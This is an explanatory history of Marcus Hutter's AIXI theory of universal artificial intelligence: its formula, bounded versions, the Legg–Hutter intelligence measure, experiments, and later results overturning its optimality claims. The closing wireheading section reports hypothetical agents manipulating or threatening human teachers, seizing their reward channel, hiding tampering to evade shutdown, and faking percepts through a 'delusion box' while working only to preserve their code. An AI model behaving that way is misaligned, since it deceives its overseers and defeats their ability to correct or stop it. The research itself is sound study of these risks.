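# Marcus Hutter's AIXI and the theory of universal artificial intelligence, 2000 to 2024

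## The equation for an ideal agent, 2000 to 2005

Universal artificial intelligence is a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would behave if it had unlimited computing power and began with no knowledge of its world. Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist, started it in 2000. The theory centers on AIXI, an agent whose whole behavior follows from one equation. At every step, AIXI takes all the computer programs that could have produced its experience so far, gives the shorter ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward under the weighted average. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers study it because it gives them an exact definition of a very capable learner that they can prove things about.

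Hutter first stated the theory in the spring of 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He proposed a formal solution to the problem of acting well when the designer knows neither the goal nor the environment in advance. By "formal" he meant that the solution is rigorously and uniquely defined, whether or not anyone can calculate it. He wrote that he had strong arguments that the resulting agent was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", where "unbiased" means free of assumptions about any particular environment. This claim went further than his proofs, and he admitted in the same report that he had trouble proving rigorously in what sense the agent was optimal.

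The report carries an address in Munich, where Hutter had taken a master's degree in computer science in 1992. He had then completed a doctorate in theoretical particle physics and spent five years developing algorithms at a medical software company. By the end of the year he was working at IDSIA, an AI research institute near Lugano in Switzerland, and in December *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) condensed the theory into a short IDSIA report. The agent was called AIξ in 2000, after the Greek letter xi that stands for its prediction rule, and AIXI by 2003. *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2004), the book that collected the results, was published by Springer in October 2004 with a copyright date of 2005, so citations give either year. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, Hutter left for the Australian National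 University in 2006.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) uses a thought experiment about unlimited computing power to explain why anyone would want a definition that no machine can execute. With unlimited computing power, perfect chess would become trivial because a program could search every line of play, but driving a car or surviving in the wild would not, because nobody has written down exactly what those problems are. Hutter proposed AIXI as the missing problem statement.

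### Acting in a known world

In Hutter's setting, an agent and an environment take turns. In each cycle the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (a camera image, say) and a numerical reward. Nonzero rewards can be rare. A chess-playing agent, for example, might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history of actions and percepts, and the best policy collects the largest total reward up to some final cycle $m$. The number of cycles the agent looks ahead is its horizon.

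The agent and the environment are both Turing machines, which are idealized computers. They share one tape for actions and one for percepts, and each has a private work tape. This separation simplifies the mathematics, though critics later objected that no real machine is separate from its environment in this way. Only the environment gives rewards, because Hutter expected that humans would eventually be the environment and would want to decide what counts as good. He noted early on that a clever agent might manipulate those humans.

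Suppose first that the agent knows the environment, in the sense of knowing the probability $\mu$ of every percept after every history. Then planning is a matter of working backward from the last cycle. At the final step, the agent computes for each action the average reward over the possible percepts and takes the best. One step earlier it does the same, adding to each immediate reward the value of the situation that follows. For a history $h$, an action $a$ and a percept $x$ with reward $r(x)$, the value is

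$$V(h)=\max_a\sum_x \mu(x\mid h,a)\,\bigl(r(x)+V(hax)\bigr).$$

The equation alternates between maximizing over the agent's choices and averaging over the environment's responses, a procedure computer scientists call expectimax. Looking ahead matters in chess, for example, where an agent with a horizon of one move would play very badly even if its reward counted the pieces on the board.

This is sequential decision theory as Richard Bellman developed it in the 1950s, so Hutter did not claim it was new. Most work on reinforcement learning (learning from reward) assumes that the agent can summarize its situation in a state that recurs. Hutter instead uses the complete history as the state, so no state ever recurs and the agent never has to assume that the latest observation contains enough information.

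### Weighing programs by their length

The main difficulty is that the agent does not know $\mu$. Ray Solomonoff had given an answer in 1964 for pure prediction, where the forecaster cannot influence what it forecasts, and Hutter built on it.

The answer needs a measure of simplicity. A universal Turing machine can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine print $x$. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, since the shortest program just lists them. Switching to a different universal machine changes $K$ by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. No algorithm computes $K$, although an algorithm can approach it from above by finding ever shorter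 programs.

Now feed a universal machine $U$ with random bits from a fair coin. The chance that the coin spells out a particular program $p$ of length $\ell(p)$ is $2^{-\ell(p)}$. Solomonoff's universal prior assigns to a string $x$ the total chance that the machine's output begins with $x$:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Hutter interprets this sum as a compromise between two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts, and the sum includes every program that reproduces the data. Ockham preferred the simplest explanation, and a program's weight halves with each additional bit of length. To predict the next symbol, one compares the total weight of the programs that continue with a 0 with that of the programs that continue with a 1.

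Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the forecasts of $\xi$ become accurate, assuming only that some computable probability rule $\mu$ generates the binary sequence. The expected squared differences between the forecasts and the true probabilities, added up over all time, stay below roughly $\tfrac12\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$, plus a constant. For a rule that takes 1,000 bits to write down, the first term is about 350. Because the total is finite, the differences must shrink toward zero. Hutter thought it fair to say that this settles the problem of sequence prediction, if one ignores the computation required.

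### The formula

AIXI puts Solomonoff's weights in the place of the unknown $\mu$. The programs now stand for environments, so they receive the agent's actions as input and print percepts. In the compact form of Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the action in cycle $k$ is

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\bigl(r_k+\cdots+r_m\bigr)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

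The equation is easiest to read from the inside out, starting with the last sum. For one complete history, from the first cycle to cycle $m$, this sum includes every program $q$ that would print exactly that history's observations $o$ and rewards $r$ in response to its actions. Each program contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$. The result is the universal mixture, a single prediction rule that averages all computable environments. Every history begins with the agent's actual past, so a program that contradicts that past contributes nothing from then on. The agent learns only through this elimination. Random environments need no extra treatment, because each one is a mixture of deterministic environments.

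The bracket in the middle is the sum of the rewards in one possible future, from the present cycle to the last. The alternating sums and maxima to its left are again the expectimax procedure, which averages over the final percept, chooses the best final action, averages over the percept before it, and so on back to the present. The leftmost symbol, $\arg\max$, returns the action with the highest value instead of the value itself. The weights need not add up to one, since dividing them all by the same number would not change which action has the highest value.

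### Two programs and two actions

A toy case with two programs illustrates the mechanism. Program 1 has length 2, so its weight is 1/4. In its world, action A always gives a reward of 0.5 and action B gives 0. Program 2 has length 4, so its weight is 1/16. In its world, A also gives 0.5, but B gives 1. After normalization, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

An agent that always plays A earns $0.5m$ over $m$ steps in either world. Suppose it tries B first and then sticks with whichever action is better. With probability 0.8 it earns nothing on the first step and 0.5 on each of the other $m-1$ steps. With probability 0.2 it earns 1 on all $m$ steps. The expected total is

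$$0.8\cdot0.5\,(m-1)+0.2\,m=0.6m-0.4.$$

At $m=4$ the two plans tie at 2. The experiment is ahead by 2.6 to 2.5 at $m=5$ and by 5.6 to 5 at $m=10$, so the agent explores only when $m$ exceeds 4. The exploration comes from planning, without an added bonus for curiosity, because the expectimax tree includes what the agent would do after seeing the result.

The threshold of 4 is the ratio of the two weights, 1/4 to 1/16. Each extra bit in program 2 doubles it, so if that program had 10 bits instead of 4, the agent would need a horizon of more than 256 steps before trying B. The choice of universal machine affects the threshold because it fixes the length of each program. Hutter wrote that AIXI depends on this choice only "slightly", since program lengths shift by no more than a constant. But a constant number of bits is a constant *factor* in the weights, and in the toy case that factor decides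 whether the agent ever discovers the better action. Results from 2015 showed how badly a poor choice of machine can affect the agent.

### The horizon, and why acting is harder than predicting

Hutter thought the horizon was the only significant arbitrary choice. A fixed final cycle is the simplest option, but in practice people decide how long to run a system based on how well it performs. Discounting rewards by a constant factor per cycle removes the final cycle but introduces an arbitrary time scale. He also considered a horizon that grows with the agent's age, remarking that humans of age $k$ usually do not plan for much more than the next $k$ years.

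An agent with an infinite horizon can fail badly, even though such a horizon seems the principled choice. Hutter described an agent that may take $l$ days of holiday after every $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work and is rewarded only for holidays. If it has 110 days to live, it does best to work for 10 days and rest for 100. If it lives forever, it can always get a longer holiday by working longer first, so it works forever and receives no reward. This happens even if the agent knows the environment perfectly, so the universal mixture is not the cause. Hutter suggested that any sufficiently large and simple number, such as $2^{2^{16}}$, might do as the horizon, and said he was unsure whether the choice of horizon would turn out to be a marginal or a central issue.

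A more serious problem is that the agent's actions determine what it sees. The universal mixture's predictions become accurate along the history the agent actually experiences, but they are not guaranteed to be accurate for actions it never tries. In the toy case with $m \le 4$, an agent that keeps playing A predicts every reward perfectly, and would do so even if B gave twice as much reward.

Some environments also allow no second attempt. Hutter's example is a pair of worlds in which the first action sends the agent either to heaven, with reward 1 forever, or to hell, with reward 0 forever, and the worlds differ in which action leads where. No policy can do well in both. In a milder case, only one of a large number of possible actions earns reward, and any agent may have to try almost all of them to find it, even if the rule turns out to be short. Hutter acknowledged that error bounds as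 strong as Solomonoff's therefore cannot hold for acting agents in general. He stated his main claim about AIXI as an expectation that no other program would learn significantly faster across all computable environments, measured in interaction cycles.

AIXI was hard to analyze even on plain sequence prediction. For a deterministic sequence of complexity $K$ and a horizon of one step, Hutter showed that AIXI makes at most on the order of $2^K$ errors. He strongly suspected that the true figure was proportional to $K$, which for a sequence of complexity 20 would reduce the bound from about a million errors to a few dozen. On his page for *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), Hutter still offers 100 to 500 euros for progress on such bounds, which he lists among the core open questions about AIXI.

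Hutter had more success, at least informally, with learning from examples. Suppose that a teacher shows the agent pairs of objects and properties, and later asks for the property of a given object. The short programs that account for the examples already contain the relation between objects and properties, because that is what makes them short. The agent then only has to learn from the rewards to look up the answer and say it, which takes a small, fixed amount of information. Without examples, the rewards would have to convey the whole relation, one right or wrong answer at a time. Hutter presented this as a plausibility argument that the agent would learn to use a teacher, even though the formula doesn't mention one.

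All these comparisons count cycles of interaction and ignore computing time, which leads to some odd results. For example, RSA is a widely used cipher whose security rests on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The instruction "factor the public key, then decode" is very short, so AIXI needs little data to learn it. Breaking the cipher therefore counts as easy by this measure, even though the factoring might take longer than the age of the universe. Hutter regarded the separation of data efficiency from computing time as one of the key insights that made an elegant theory possible, but anyone who wants to build a working system has to consider both.

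### AIXItl, the bounded version

AIXI is incomputable because of its innermost sum. Evaluating this sum requires knowing which programs print a given sequence of percepts. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify them. A computer could run all programs side by side for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one found to print the sequence, and its choice of action would eventually settle on the right one. But there would be no way to tell whether it had already settled, and the convergence is extremely slow.

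Hutter first considered counting only environment programs of at most $l$ bits that respond within $t$ steps. The resulting agent is computable, but it takes about $2^l$ times as much computation as brute-force planning in a single known environment. He dismissed the idea because the agent provably beats only a class of brute-force planners, and a brute-force chess player with a reasonable time limit plays very poorly.

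The version he kept, AIXItl, searches over policies instead of environments. In every cycle, each candidate program prints an action and an estimate of the future reward it will earn. A useless program could print an enormous estimate, so Hutter admits only programs proven never to overestimate, after any history, the reward expected from them under the universal mixture. The algorithm runs as follows.

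1. Generate every string up to a chosen proof length $l_P$, check which strings are valid proofs that some program never overrates itself, and keep those programs.
2. Discard the programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. Put a limit of $t$ steps per cycle on the rest. If a program exceeds it, set its estimate for that cycle to zero.
4. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history so far.
5. Take the action of the program with the highest estimate, receive the next percept, and return to step 4.

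The method works because a computer can approach the value of the best policy from below. Rewards are never negative in this version, so environments that the computation has not yet reached can only add to an estimate. Given enough time and long enough proofs, there are admissible programs whose estimates come as close to the true optimum as one likes.

Hutter's theorem states that AIXItl is at least as good as any program within the three limits, judged by the estimates that programs can justify. Each cycle takes time of order $t\cdot2^l$. For programs of 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, the factor $2^l$ is about $10^{301}$. AIXItl must also search through proofs before the first cycle, which takes time of order $l_P^2\cdot2^{l_P}$. Because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program, this search takes longer than all the cycles in any realistic lifetime combined.

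Hutter listed further limits. A program may find good actions quickly but take too long to justify them with a high estimate, so AIXItl passes it over. Another may never overestimate its own value, but there may be no proof of this, or only one longer than $l_P$. The leading program can also change from one cycle to the next, so each has to continue from positions that others created, like a chess player taking over a stranger's game. In a separate construction, Hutter replaced the factor $2^l$ with one close to 1, but this made the additive constant even larger.

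Hutter conceded that his theory seems to move the problem of AI to a different level without solving it in practice. He argued that what remains is purely a question of computation, and that a formal theory can be a great step forward even when nobody can compute with it. He also raised an objection to the first claim, which he called serious. Evolution has performed an enormous amount of computation, and our genes may store results that no short program could recover in reasonable time. The definition could then be correct and still not help anyone find an efficient algorithm, because the important part of intelligence would be in those stored results.

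## The intelligence measure, working approximations and the failure of the optimality claims, 2005 to 2016

Hutter had called AIXI the most intelligent unbiased agent possible when there was no agreed definition of machine intelligence. He set out to supply one with Shane Legg, his doctoral student at IDSIA. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condensed dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

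Their formula follows the sentence closely. The goal is to collect reward, and the wide range of environments is the set $E$ of all computable ones. The universal intelligence of a policy $\pi$, which researchers now usually call its Legg–Hutter intelligence, is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $V_\mu^\pi$ is the policy's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of that environment. Legg and Hutter wanted no adjustable horizon. A discount factor of 0.95 per cycle, for instance, makes an agent look about 20 cycles ahead, but whatever the limit, some task requires looking further ahead. They therefore allowed only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, which makes the timing of rewards part of each environment's description.

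The weights favor agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also fits and gives 58. A sensible guess can still be wrong, as in one of Legg and Hutter's examples, where a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and hands one over each time the player says yes. By the thirteenth round any intelligent player says yes, but this time the questioner shoots the player. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg and Hutter want the measure to credit the intelligent player, because yes was the better choice given the earlier rounds.

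$\Upsilon$ is incomputable because $K$ is, but Legg and Hutter argued informally about how it ranks simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no regularities. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because it excels in one fairly complex environment with a small weight and fails in trivial ones. An agent that records which action has brought the best rewards after each observation, and acts at random 10% of the time, should do better than either. It still cannot learn to alternate between two actions, because it doesn't remember its last one. A version with a longer memory can, but it fails on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom brings a small reward in every cycle and climbing brings none until the agent slides down. One trip up and down brings more than five times the reward of resting for two cycles, so an agent that adds up its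 next two rewards will climb. Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would rank, since much of the brain is specialized for the human senses.

AIXI has the highest score, but this is not independent evidence in its favor, because the sum is in effect a policy's expected reward under the universal mixture, which AIXI maximizes by definition. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that they had derived the measure from an ordering of agents in Hutter's book, which he had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. They also acknowledged that the ranking of agents can change with the universal Turing machine that determines $K$, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

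In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), Legg developed the measure further and ended by warning that a machine able to achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments would come close to having absolute power. He argued that people should prepare carefully, which might avert a disaster and bring about great prosperity. In 2010 he founded the AI company DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought it in 2014.

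### A version that runs

Hutter's bounded agent, AIXItl, was far too slow to use. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, by Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), described the first version of AIXI that a workstation could run, and the final account appeared in a journal in 2011. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, keeps AIXI's division into learning and planning but replaces both parts.

For learning, the agent replaces the sum over all programs with a method called context tree weighting. This method combines rules that predict the next bit of experience from the most recent ones. For example, a rule might make one prediction if the last bit was 1 and check the bit before that if it was 0. Each rule forms a tree of questions, with a probability estimated from past data at the end of each branch. Context tree weighting averages the predictions of all trees up to a depth $D$ and gives smaller trees more weight.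 The number of trees grows doubly exponentially with $D$, but they share branches, so the work for each new bit grows only in proportion to $D$. The method computes the average exactly, but limiting the depth makes the agent less general, because it can only find patterns that show up in the last $D$ bits. In the experiments, $D$ was between 32 and 96.

For planning, Monte Carlo tree search replaces the full expectimax calculation, whose computing time grows exponentially with the horizon. The agent uses its learned model to simulate possible futures, typically a few hundred to a few thousand per decision. Within the part of the tree it has built, it favors actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried, and beyond that it chooses actions at random. It records the average reward that follows each action, and with enough simulations these averages converge to the expectimax values.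 The agent also updates its model with the simulated percepts during the search and restores the earlier state afterwards, so it can take into account what it would learn along the way.

Veness and colleagues gave the agent no rules for any of the games. It came close to the best possible play on eight small ones:

| Game | Average reward per cycle | Cycles of experience | Search time per cycle |
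|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 0.50 | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended tiger | 3.97 | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.24 | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Tic-tac-toe (random opponent) | 0.60 | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.25 | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

Each game has its own reward scale. In Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, the second player can win at most 1/18, or about 0.06, per round on average against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy. In the tiger game, the agent receives 10 for opening the door that hides gold and −100 for opening the one that hides a tiger. It can also listen, for a reward of −1, and get a clue that is right 85% of the time. The extended version requires the agent to listen while seated and then stand up before it opens a door.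 When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a planner that only compares first moves, the score on that version fell from 3.97 to −0.97. The simpler planner did about as well on most of the other games, which they attributed to their modest choice of tests.

The hardest test was a Pacman game with about $10^{60}$ states, in which the agent sensed only nearby walls, the smell of food, and any food or ghosts in its line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

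Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect such an agent to cope with real images or sound. Their agent planned only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, often too few to see the benefit of exploring. They made it explore by acting at random during training, in some games 99.99% of the time at first.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, used sampling to turn $\Upsilon$ into a practical test. They generated random programs in a language with eight basic symbols, used each program as an environment, and averaged the rewards an agent earned. Short programs come up more often in such a sample, so they did not need to calculate each environment's complexity. They ran each program a second time with the rewards reversed, which gives a random agent a score of zero. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, MC-AIXI ranked first, ahead of three versions of Q-learning,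 a standard reinforcement learning method. It learned slowly and lost this advantage in shorter episodes. Minor changes to the language did not alter the results much, but Legg and Veness had tried only one language and called the dependence on this choice perhaps the measure's most worrying potential problem. Both the agent and the test are now outdated as demonstrations of capability.

### Eight ways to be optimal

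Veness and colleagues could still write that Hutter had rigorously shown AIXI to be optimal in many senses. He had published these results between 2002 and 2005, and in his book he went beyond them and wrote that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". Jan Leike, a later doctoral student of Hutter's at the Australian National University, examined what was left of this claim. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, compared eight notions of optimality:

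| Notion | What a policy must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal reward | Receive the highest reward at every step | Impossible in most environments |
| Optimal policy | Match an agent that knows the true environment | Impossible while the agent still has to learn |
| Pareto optimality | Have no rival that does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy qualifies |
| Balanced Pareto optimality | Have the highest average value across environments, using the prior's weights | Depends on the prior |
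| Bayes optimality | Maximize expected reward under some universal mixture | Depends on the prior |
| Probably approximately correct | Come close to the optimal value by a known time, with high probability | Likely impossible for so large a class |
| Asymptotic optimality | Approach the optimal value in the long run | Possible, but AIXI fails |
| Sublinear regret | Lose less and less per step, on average, compared with the best policy | Impossible if mistakes can be permanent |

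Laurent Orseau, a computer scientist, had proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, meaning that in some computable environments it never comes to act optimally. This happens because AIXI can stop exploring too soon, like the agent in the earlier toy case that kept playing A.

Most of the other negative results come from *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), so Hutter helped to undermine his own claims. The paper shows that every policy is Pareto optimal, and the proof is short. If some rival did at least as well as policy $\pi$ in every environment and better in one, there would be a first history after which the two act differently and the rival goes on to do better. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that replays this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s next action, and 0 forever otherwise. Specifying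 this environment takes only one finite history and one action, so it is computable even if $\pi$ is not. In it $\pi$ beats the rival, which contradicts the assumption. Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal was therefore correct, but it doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other agent, even one that never does anything.

In 2002 Hutter had also proved a theorem about self-optimizing policies, whose average reward approaches the optimum in every environment of a class. If a class allows any such policy, an agent that averages over that class is self-optimizing too. Legg and Hutter relied on this when they wrote that AIXI does well in bandit problems (repeated choices among slot machines with unknown payoffs) and many other standard tasks. But the theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, which considers all computable environments. That class includes Hutter's heaven-and-hell worlds, so it allows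 no self-optimizing policy. The theorem would apply to an agent that considered only bandits, for example.

### The dogmatic prior

The remaining claims depend on the universal prior, and Leike and Hutter showed how much damage a bad one can do. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and a small number $\varepsilon$. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like the universal mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. Then define a new mixture,

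$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so this is a legitimate universal mixture, and an agent that maximizes reward under it is an AIXI agent. Leike and Hutter call its prior the dogmatic prior because the agent conforms to $\pi$ to avoid hell.

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the threatening environment $\nu$ has about 99% of the weight after normalization. If values run from 0 to 1, disobeying $\pi$ is then worth at most 0.0099, even when the original mixture $\xi$ predicts the maximum reward for it. Obeying is worth $\pi$'s expected value under $\xi$, so the agent obeys whenever that value is more than 0.01.

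Experience never corrects the belief, because evidence shifts weight between hypotheses only when their predictions differ, and $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions for an agent that follows $\pi$. Deviating from $\pi$ would immediately show which is right, but the agent expects that it would then lose all future reward.

Leike and Hutter applied this to sequence prediction, a task in which Solomonoff's method does well. If each correct bit earns a reward of 1, a policy that gets only every third bit right averages 1/3. This is well above $\varepsilon$, so a dogmatic AIXI sticks to the policy and does worse than random guessing. An agent that looks only one step ahead avoids this, because it can foresee that the policy's next guess will be wrong. In a bandit problem, the dogmatic agent can stay forever with any machine that gives some reward.

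The prior also does not need an elaborate universal Turing machine. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the dogmatic machine can simulate the original one with 7 extra bits. Those 7 bits add only a few errors to the guarantee for pure prediction, but they can determine everything an acting agent ever does. AIXI therefore has no counterpart to the theorem that the choice of machine hardly matters for Kolmogorov complexity.

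Legg–Hutter intelligence has the same weakness. For any version of the measure, some AIXI with a different universal prior scores arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some version. In Leike and Hutter's simplest example, the mixture gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment in which the first action leads to heaven or hell, and 0.001 to everything else. A policy that starts with the right action scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001, whatever it does afterwards.

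Two further constructions are more contrived. Leike and Hutter's indifference prior makes all policies equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime, but its shortest program must be longer than the number of steps in the agent's life. Leike's thesis adds a prior that prevents AIXItl from acting at all, because the proofs AIXItl needs about its candidate programs do not exist.

Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a *relative* theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. They thought it might still serve as a gold standard for AI. Even with a bad prior, AIXI learns the value of the policy it follows. For instance, the dogmatic predictor learns quite accurately that it will get a third of its bits right.

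### The search for a natural machine

The theory would need a definition of a natural machine to exclude dogmatic machines on the grounds that nobody would choose one. Markus Müller had tried to find such a definition in 2010 by searching for a stable distribution over universal machines, based on how easily they simulate one another. This distribution would have singled out the simplest machines, but he proved that it does not exist. The theory could instead require that the chosen machine and some reference machine can simulate each other with short programs. Someone would still have to choose the reference machine, and the 7 bits in the example above suggest that the requirement would not exclude much.

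Even a natural choice of universal machine would not explain why simple environments deserve more weight. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Dominitz and Manski welcome Legg and Hutter's attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but reject their appeal to Occam's razor. They consider simplicity a vague notion and know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Some machine learning theorists defend the razor as a way to learn reliably, without assuming that the truth is simple. Dominitz and Manski also object to choosing a single hypothesis when several fit the data.

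Part of this criticism is mistaken. Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has chosen a machine, and the universal mixture keeps every hypothesis that fits. The objection to the weights is stronger, because changing the weights alone can make AIXI dogmatic. But the decision theory that Dominitz and Manski prefer does not solve the problem. Its first step is to discard any option if another does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. If all computable environments are possible, this step discards no policies, because every policy is Pareto optimal. The second step is to choose among the remaining options, and Dominitz and Manski themselves say there is no single best way to do that.

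### More exploration, and what it costs

The other reply is to change the agent. Leike and Hutter attributed AIXI's failure to a lack of exploration, which preserves any bias in the prior. Tor Lattimore, another of Hutter's doctoral students, had described a remedy called BayesExp in 2013. BayesExp normally acts like AIXI, but when it expects to learn enough from exploring, it explores for the length of its planning horizon. Its value approaches the optimum on average over time, whichever universal prior it uses.

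Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, does this more simply. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a whole planning horizon as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. Under the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon=0.01$, about one draw in a hundred would come from the original mixture, and the agent could then disobey and find out that the threat was empty. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that the expected gap between this agent's value and the optimal value shrinks to zero. The proof covers any countable class of environments that contains the true one, but it does not establish how fast the gap shrinks.

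Leike and colleagues also proved a result about regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. The heaven-and-hell worlds show that no learner can guarantee that its average regret per step goes to zero in every environment. They therefore assumed that mistakes are recoverable, meaning that an agent that has followed even the worst policy for a long time can switch to the best one and regain almost all the value it would otherwise have had. Under this assumption and some mild conditions on the discounting, the average regret per step of Thompson sampling goes to zero.

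In many environments an agent cannot recover from some mistakes, and asymptotic optimality gives it no reason to avoid them. Once the agent is in a trap where every action earns nothing, every action is optimal, so it meets the criterion. It even has to enter traps deliberately, since any of them might contain a large reward. BayesExp, for example, must take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also waste its first billion steps and still meet the criterion, which depends only on behavior in the limit. Leike thought asymptotic optimality was the only objective and nontrivial notion of optimality left for the general problem, but he accepted a dilemma that the philosopher Toby Ord had put to him, in which an agent either gets caught in a trap or fails to be asymptotically optimal.

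## Would an ideal reward maximizer cheat? Wireheading and agent incentives, 2005 to 2022

All the results so far take the reward as given. In practice, some channel carries it from a person or program to the agent, and the agent may find it easier to interfere with that channel than to do the task. Researchers call this wireheading. In the classic animal case, James Olds and Peter Milner's 1954 experiment, rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure center of their own brains, and forgot to eat and sleep.

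In his 2003 article, which appeared in print in 2007, Hutter thought that a sufficiently intelligent agent might psychologically manipulate or threaten its human teachers to get more reward. He believed any successful AI would cause this problem, not just AIXI. He worried less about an agent hacking directly into its reward signal. He thought this was unlikely to help the agent survive in the long run, so AIXI would probably avoid it, just as most people avoid hard drugs.

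Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, took the opposite view. According to LessWrong (2020), he argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and would then not do what its users were trying to train it to do. In his 2012 overview, Hutter still answered "Likely no" to the question of whether a robot with an AIXI brain would take drugs, because they would lead to its death and so to little long-term reward. But he referred readers to a new paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that suggested otherwise.

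The survival argument depends on how dangerous tampering is. Suppose an agent has 10 steps left and the task earns a reward of 0.8 per step, for a total of 8. Tampering takes one step and then earns 1 per step, for a total of 9. If tampering carries a probability $p$ of immediate shutdown, its expected reward is $9(1-p)$, so the agent refrains only if $p$ is more than 1/9, or about 11%. With 100 steps left, the totals are 80 and 99, and $p$ has to exceed about 19%. A more capable agent could also lower the risk by hiding what it does, so the threat of shutdown would deter it less.

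If an agent instead judges futures by its present reward function, and that function assigns 0 to tampering and 8 to the task, the agent will prefer the task even with no risk of shutdown. Much of the later work is an attempt to make this idea precise.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave AIXI-like agents a "delusion box". It sits between the world and the agent's senses and runs any program the agent chooses, so the agent can replace whatever it would have perceived. Ring and Orseau compared four agents, each with a different objective.

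The reinforcement learner maximizes reward, which is part of its percepts, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward per step it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Its expected reward per step is more than $P$ if it uses the box and less than $P\bar r+(1-P)$ if it doesn't. The agent therefore uses the box once $P$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, if not earlier. For a task with an average reward of 0.8 per step, this threshold is about 83%.

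A goal seeker is rewarded when its observations pass some test, and the reward halves with each step of delay. If the honest route takes 10 actions but 3 faked observations would pass the test, the agent will choose the box as long as it puts the probability that the box exists above $2^{3-10}$, which is less than 1%. A prediction seeker is rewarded for guessing its next percept correctly, so it uses the box to produce a sequence that is easy to guess.

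Only the knowledge seeker avoids using the box constantly. It seeks percepts that eliminate as many hypotheses about the world as possible, and it learns nothing about the outside world from a sequence it has written itself. Ring and Orseau concluded that such an agent might be best suited for artificial general intelligence. It behaves as its design intends, which was their standard, but it has no particular reason to do anything useful for people.

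The comparison with drugs was also weaker than Hutter had supposed. Drugs impair the user's judgment, whereas the reinforcement learner changes only its reward and can still reason and observe the world. Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent had something to lose. In a simple case, the best reward seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because the box provides full reward as long as the code survives. Hutter had expected concern for survival to prevent tampering, but in this model the agent tampers and then works only to survive. Ring and Orseau offered most of this as "statements" with supporting arguments, not as full theorems.

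### Learning the goal from the reward

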